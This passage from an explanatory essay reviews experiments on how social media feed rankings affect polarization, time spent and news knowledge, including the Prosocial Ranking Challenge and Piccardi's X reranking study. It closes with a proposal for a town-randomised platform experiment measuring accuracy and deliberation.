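Ranked and chronological feeds differ in many ways, and some of the effects may cancel out. To avoid this problem, Piccardi and colleagues moved only one kind of post in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025). For ten days in 2024, a browser extension reordered the X feeds of 1,256 people. A language model identified posts that were hostile to political opponents or to democracy, much as in Jia's earlier study. The extension moved these posts down for some participants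 and up for others.

People who saw fewer hostile posts felt warmer towards the other party, by about 2 points on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt colder. These opposite shifts are good evidence that the posts caused the change. Likes and reposts didn't change significantly. Ten days is too short to show whether the effect would last. The extension also didn't work in phone apps. Martin Saveski, one of the researchers, told Makin of *Scientific American* that changing feeds in apps was technically harder.

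*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 US election. A browser extension sent the posts at the top of each user's feed to a server, which changed the selection or order of the posts and sent them back. Users in the control group had the same half-second delay, so a slower feed can't explain the results. The final sample had 9,386 people, of whom up to 3,739 completed the last survey.

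The team tested five rankers, three of them chosen through a competition among researchers. The table shows each ranker's effects in standard deviations, and an asterisk marks effects significant at the 5% level.

| Ranker | What it did | Affective polarization | Reported experience | News knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning | −0.015 | −0.025 | +0.041 |
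| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same and moved down insults and moral outrage | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.028 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts, mainly with ones that defied party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.019 |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political and social posts with ones that a language model expected both parties' supporters to value | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.019 |
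| Add News | Added posts from 95 credible outlets, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.089 |
| All five together | | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.024 |

These effects are small, even though the changes to the feed were large. The two bridging rankers, for example, moved the average post by about 30% of the list's length, or 15 places in a list of 50.

On the 100-point scale, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other one fell by about 1.5 points, from an average of 40. That fall just misses statistical significance at the 5% level. Only the broader index, which also covers how comfortable people would be with friends from each party, reaches it. Stray and colleagues compare the fall with the long-term rise in American polarization of about 0.6 points a year, so it would undo two and a half years of that rise, but the comparison makes the result sound firmer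 than it is.

The broader result could still be luck. Stray's team preregistered ten main outcomes. If the rankers had no effect on any of them, and the outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one would be significant at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Still, a small reduction in polarization seems likely, because the estimates for all five rankers are in the same direction and Piccardi's experiment had already found a similar effect.

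The effects on time were mixed. Users spent 0.32 minutes more a day on X (about +11% relative to average use in the sample), 0.37 minutes less on Facebook (about −7%) and 0.20 minutes less on Reddit (about −11%). The increase on X suggests that X's own ranking wasn't maximizing the time desktop users spent there. Total time fell by 0.19 minutes a day, but that result is too uncertain to rule out no change.

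The score for reported experience combines answers to questions such as whether people had learned something useful, had a meaningful connection with others or seen something bad for the world. It fell most for Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, which both inserted posts from accounts that users hadn't chosen to follow. Some people may have wanted the posts that these replaced, or found the new ones unpleasant. Mill would have accepted some discomfort for the sake of hearing other views, but a platform that ranks for retention may not be willing to cause it.

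A fifth experiment suggests that a feed can promote fewer toxic posts without users liking it less. In *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, Brady and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 2,000 American partisans to one of three Bluesky feeds for eight weeks: one ranked for engagement, one in chronological order, and one that gave less weight to politically extreme users. According to Northwestern University (2026), where Brady works, the engagement ranking amplified toxic and moralised political posts, while the redesigned feed reduced that amplification without making the overall experience worse.

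### Did anyone learn anything?

Add News, which should have had the best chance of making people better informed, did not measurably improve their knowledge of recent political news. Stray's team showed participants five recent political headlines, some of them altered to be false, and asked whether each event had happened. People who received the extra news scored 0.089 standard deviations lower than the control group (95% confidence interval about −0.22 to +0.04). The difference may be due to chance, but a large improvement is unlikely.

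The news may still have been useful. The ranker picked stories similar to what each person had already been shown, so a baseball fan may have got more baseball news, while the test covered matters such as Supreme Court rulings and the war in Gaza. The test's headlines also came from the top stories on Google News, which people could have learned about elsewhere. Someone who came to understand a local dispute better would not have scored higher for it.

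The effect on knowledge also differed between political groups, which the averages don't show. Across the five rankers, knowledge fell by 0.15 standard deviations among participants who weren't Democrats and rose by a statistically insignificant 0.05 among Democrats. The difference is nearly four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, even though the team compared several groups on several outcomes. The cause is unclear, and a platform that adopted one of these rankers would need to find it, because a calmer feed would not justify leaving one political group less informed.

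The other evidence on knowledge also shows no clear effect. Facebook users in the Meta experiment saw a much larger share of untrustworthy content without becoming measurably less knowledgeable. Garrett (2026), in *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, followed two large panels of Americans, one during the 2020 election and one during the pandemic. Using Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram wasn't associated with a significant decline in people's ability to tell true claims from false ones. These results suggest that social media doesn't make most people believe falsehoods. But Garrett compared amounts of use, not rankings, so his findings don't show whether a better ranking could leave people better informed.

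There is even less evidence on deliberation. Researchers reported no results from these experiments on whether people gave better reasons, answered their opponents or heard from those a decision would affect. Stray's team used a reasoning score to choose posts, but that doesn't show whether the discussion under them improved. Researchers have mostly measured polarization, which is a risky substitute for truth. Of the five rankers, Add News had the largest estimated reduction in polarization but the lowest estimated score for knowledge.

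### Why the results differ

The experiments contradict each other less than their headlines suggest. Neither Gauthier's team nor Guess's team found an effect from turning the ranking off. Gauthier's team found an effect only when people who had been using a chronological feed turned the ranking on, which Guess's experiment at Meta didn't test. A ranking can shape whom people follow during their first months on a platform, and an experiment that begins years later would miss that effect.

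The platforms also differ in how much politics they show. In the Meta experiments, political content made up about 14% of what the control group saw on Facebook and 5% on Instagram, according to a separate analysis by Cunningham (2023). In Gauthier's data from X, it made up 47% of the chronological feed and 50% of the ranked one. The researchers classified posts differently, so these figures aren't exactly comparable, but reordering an X feed clearly affects more of the political content a person reads.

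Some outcomes are also harder to change than others. People form party loyalties over many years, but they may have no settled view of a new criminal investigation. Feeds are also only one influence on party feelings. Cunningham cites research by Boxell and colleagues showing that, between 1996 and 2012, polarization in the United States grew most among the groups least likely to use the internet and social media.

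"No significant effect" can mean that there is no effect or that the experiment was too small to find it. As a rule of thumb, an experiment will detect a true effect four times in five if the effect is 2.8 times its standard error. All figures in this table are in standard deviations, and the standard errors for Gauthier's experiment come from the published p-values.

| Comparison | Estimate | Standard error | Smallest effect it would reliably detect |
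|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier, ranking on: policy views | 0.12 | 0.043 | 0.12 |
| Gauthier, ranking off: policy views | 0.02 | 0.023 | 0.06 |
| Gauthier, ranking on: polarization and party loyalty | 0.00 | 0.018 | 0.05 |
| Stray, all rankers: polarization | −0.03 | 0.012 | 0.03 |
| Stray, all rankers: news knowledge | −0.02 | 0.046 | 0.13 |
| Stray, Add News: news knowledge | −0.09 | 0.066 | 0.18 |

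Gauthier's experiment would have detected an effect from turning the ranking off even if it were half as large as the one from turning it on, so finding none is evidence that any effect is smaller than that. Its result for polarization is less conclusive because it can't rule out a change as small as the one Stray's team found, so both results may be right. The 0.12 shift in policy views is about the smallest that Gauthier's experiment could reliably detect. An effect near that limit is more likely to reach statistical significance when chance exaggerates it, so the true shift may be smaller.

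The knowledge results are by far the least precise. Stray's team could compare each person's feelings about the parties with their earlier answers, which removes much of the variation between people. That works less well for knowledge, which was measured with a short quiz whose questions changed every time. Measuring knowledge as precisely as polarization would have required about 15 times as many participants.

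Researchers in this field know about the problem. In the published reviews of Brady's plan, one referee warned that the experiment could detect effects only down to 0.10 standard deviations, while a much larger study with some of the field's bigger effects had found only 0.03 to 0.06. Another objected that participants would use new, anonymous accounts, without the friends and reputations that most people have on social media.

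### What happens to the posts themselves

These experiments barely examined how ranking affects what people write. Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that authors learn from ranking which messages spread, and that this gradually changes what is available for everyone to read. Ranking could therefore seriously harm public debate even if its effects on individual readers are small.

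Suppose an experiment changes the feeds of 5,000 people on a platform with 50 million users. An author with 10,000 followers can expect only one of them to be in the experiment. The author won't notice any change in the response to a post, and so has no reason to write differently. Users in both groups still choose from the same posts, which authors wrote for the old ranking.

In a simple model, the effect of changing the ranking for everyone has two parts:

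effect on a platform = effect of the user's own ranking + effect of everyone else's ranking

An experiment that randomises individuals measures a new ranking's direct effect on readers, but misses the effect of authors adapting to it. Suppose the ranking directly improves readers' knowledge by 0.03 standard deviations, and more careful writing by authors would add another 0.10. The experiment would measure a gain of 0.03, although adopting the ranking would produce a gain of 0.13. If authors instead learned to fake whatever the ranking rewarded, and this lowered readers' knowledge by 0.10, the experiment would still measure a gain of 0.03, although adopting the ranking would lower knowledge by 0.07.

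The second part may well be larger. The political scientist Munger has argued that feedback from audiences to authors is by far the biggest effect of social media. The Polish party that said it made its posts more negative after Facebook's 2018 change is an example of this feedback.

Stray and colleagues expect that a platform-wide change would reduce polarization more than their experiment did, because politicians and journalists would write more constructive posts to reach people. That could happen, but their rankers raise posts that show signs of compassion and curiosity, which writers can easily add to a misleading post. The experiment can't show which of these responses would be more common.

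### An experiment that would answer the question

To find out whether engagement ranking can stand in for truth and good deliberation, a platform would have to change the ranking for whole communities and measure what people learn and how they argue.

The unit of randomisation would be the town. The platform would choose 300 towns where many people follow local accounts and groups, and assign 100 to each of three feeds:

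- **Engagement:** the platform's current ranking.
- **Chronological:** posts from followed accounts, newest first.
- **Accuracy and reasons:** a ranking that adds predicted ratings for accuracy and reason-giving to the engagement score, and tries to show each correction to at least half of the people who saw the error.

Comparing the engagement-ranked feed with the chronological feed would show whether ranking by engagement is better than not scoring posts at all. Comparing it with the third feed would show what the platform loses by using engagement as a proxy.

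Most of a local author's readers would have the same feed, so the author would have a reason to adapt to it. The platform should tell authors at the start what the ranking rewards. In the towns with a new feed, a random tenth of users would keep the engagement ranking. If these users differed from users in the engagement towns, who have the same ranking, the cause would be the change in what other people write and share. Differences from their own neighbours would come mostly from the neighbours' new feed.

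The experiment would need measures of both the posts and the people:

| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| Do people see accurate posts? | Politically balanced panels and fact-checkers rate a random sample of viewed posts, without knowing which feed each came from |
| Do errors get answered? | The share of people who see a false claim and then see the correction within a week |
| Do people know more? | A 30-question test on local and national issues |
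| Can people argue both sides? | The number of distinct reasons a person can give for each side, with a check on whether the reasons are true |
| Do people answer each other? | Trained coders score whole discussions for reasons, respect and replies to opposing points |
| Who gets heard? | How unequally views are spread among authors, and how many people stop posting after abuse or a removal |
| What do authors write? | Accuracy and reasoning in a random sample of all new posts, including those that few people see |

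The knowledge test and the count of reasons should be the two main outcomes, because they measure what people gain from the discussion. Independent researchers should choose the test questions from issues that towns in all three groups are debating, so that the test doesn't favour topics that suit one feed. A longer test would also reduce noise. If a five-question test has a reliability of 0.4 (an invented figure), adding 25 similar questions raises it to 0.8. The same gain in knowledge, measured in standard deviations, would then be about 1.4 times as large.

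Randomising towns reduces the statistical power, because people in the same town share a school debate, a newspaper and much else. Suppose researchers survey 200 people in each town, and 1% of the variation in test scores comes from differences between towns. The usual correction divides the sample by:

1 + (200 − 1) × 0.01 = 2.99

The 20,000 people surveyed for each feed therefore provide as much information as about 6,700 unrelated people. The experiment would reliably detect a difference between two feeds as small as about 0.05 standard deviations. Surveying more people in each town could lower that minimum only to about 0.04, so a platform that wanted more precision should add towns.

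The experiment should run for at least a year after a two-month baseline period, with surveys after three, six and twelve months. When YouTube and Facebook changed how much quality counted in their rankings, the early effects on use later reversed, in Facebook's case after up to two years. The platform should therefore keep a smaller version running for a second year. Researchers should also report results separately for new accounts, whose owners haven't yet chosen whom to follow under the old ranking. Gauthier's results suggest that any effect may be largest for them.

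To avoid a dispute like the one over Facebook's emergency changes, the experiment should also have independent researchers hold the list of which towns have which feed, and the platform should give them a dated record of every change to ranking or moderation. The platform might still have to make changes in an emergency, but the researchers could then compare the results from before and after those changes.

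The researchers should decide beforehand how large a loss from engagement ranking would be acceptable, say 0.1 standard deviations, and pass it only if the results rule out a larger loss on both main outcomes. Finding no significant difference isn't enough. They should also set minimums for the other measures, because engagement ranking would still have failed a town if its residents knew as much as people in the other towns but the parents of disabled children had stopped posting.

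Only a large platform could run the full experiment, because few towns have enough people on smaller ones, but independent researchers could try parts of it. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti et al., 2026) describes how Bluesky's open design lets outsiders change the recommendations and moderation that real users experience. Researchers wouldn't need the company's permission to test whether authors adapt to a new feed, if they could persuade most members of some existing communities to adopt it. Communities that agreed might be unusual, so the researchers should recruit them first and then randomise which ones get the new feed.

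National politicians and large news organisations are the hardest authors to test, because their readers live in all 300 towns. They would have little reason to change what they write for a feed that only some of those readers use, so the experiment would probably understate the effect of a nationwide change. A platform operating in many countries could introduce a new ranking one country at a time, in random order, but it would have few countries to compare, and an election or a war could obscure the effect. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) recommends combining experiments at a relevant scale with models of how the whole system works. Researchers could use the responses of local authors to estimate how national ones would adapt, then check the estimate as the new ranking reached each country.
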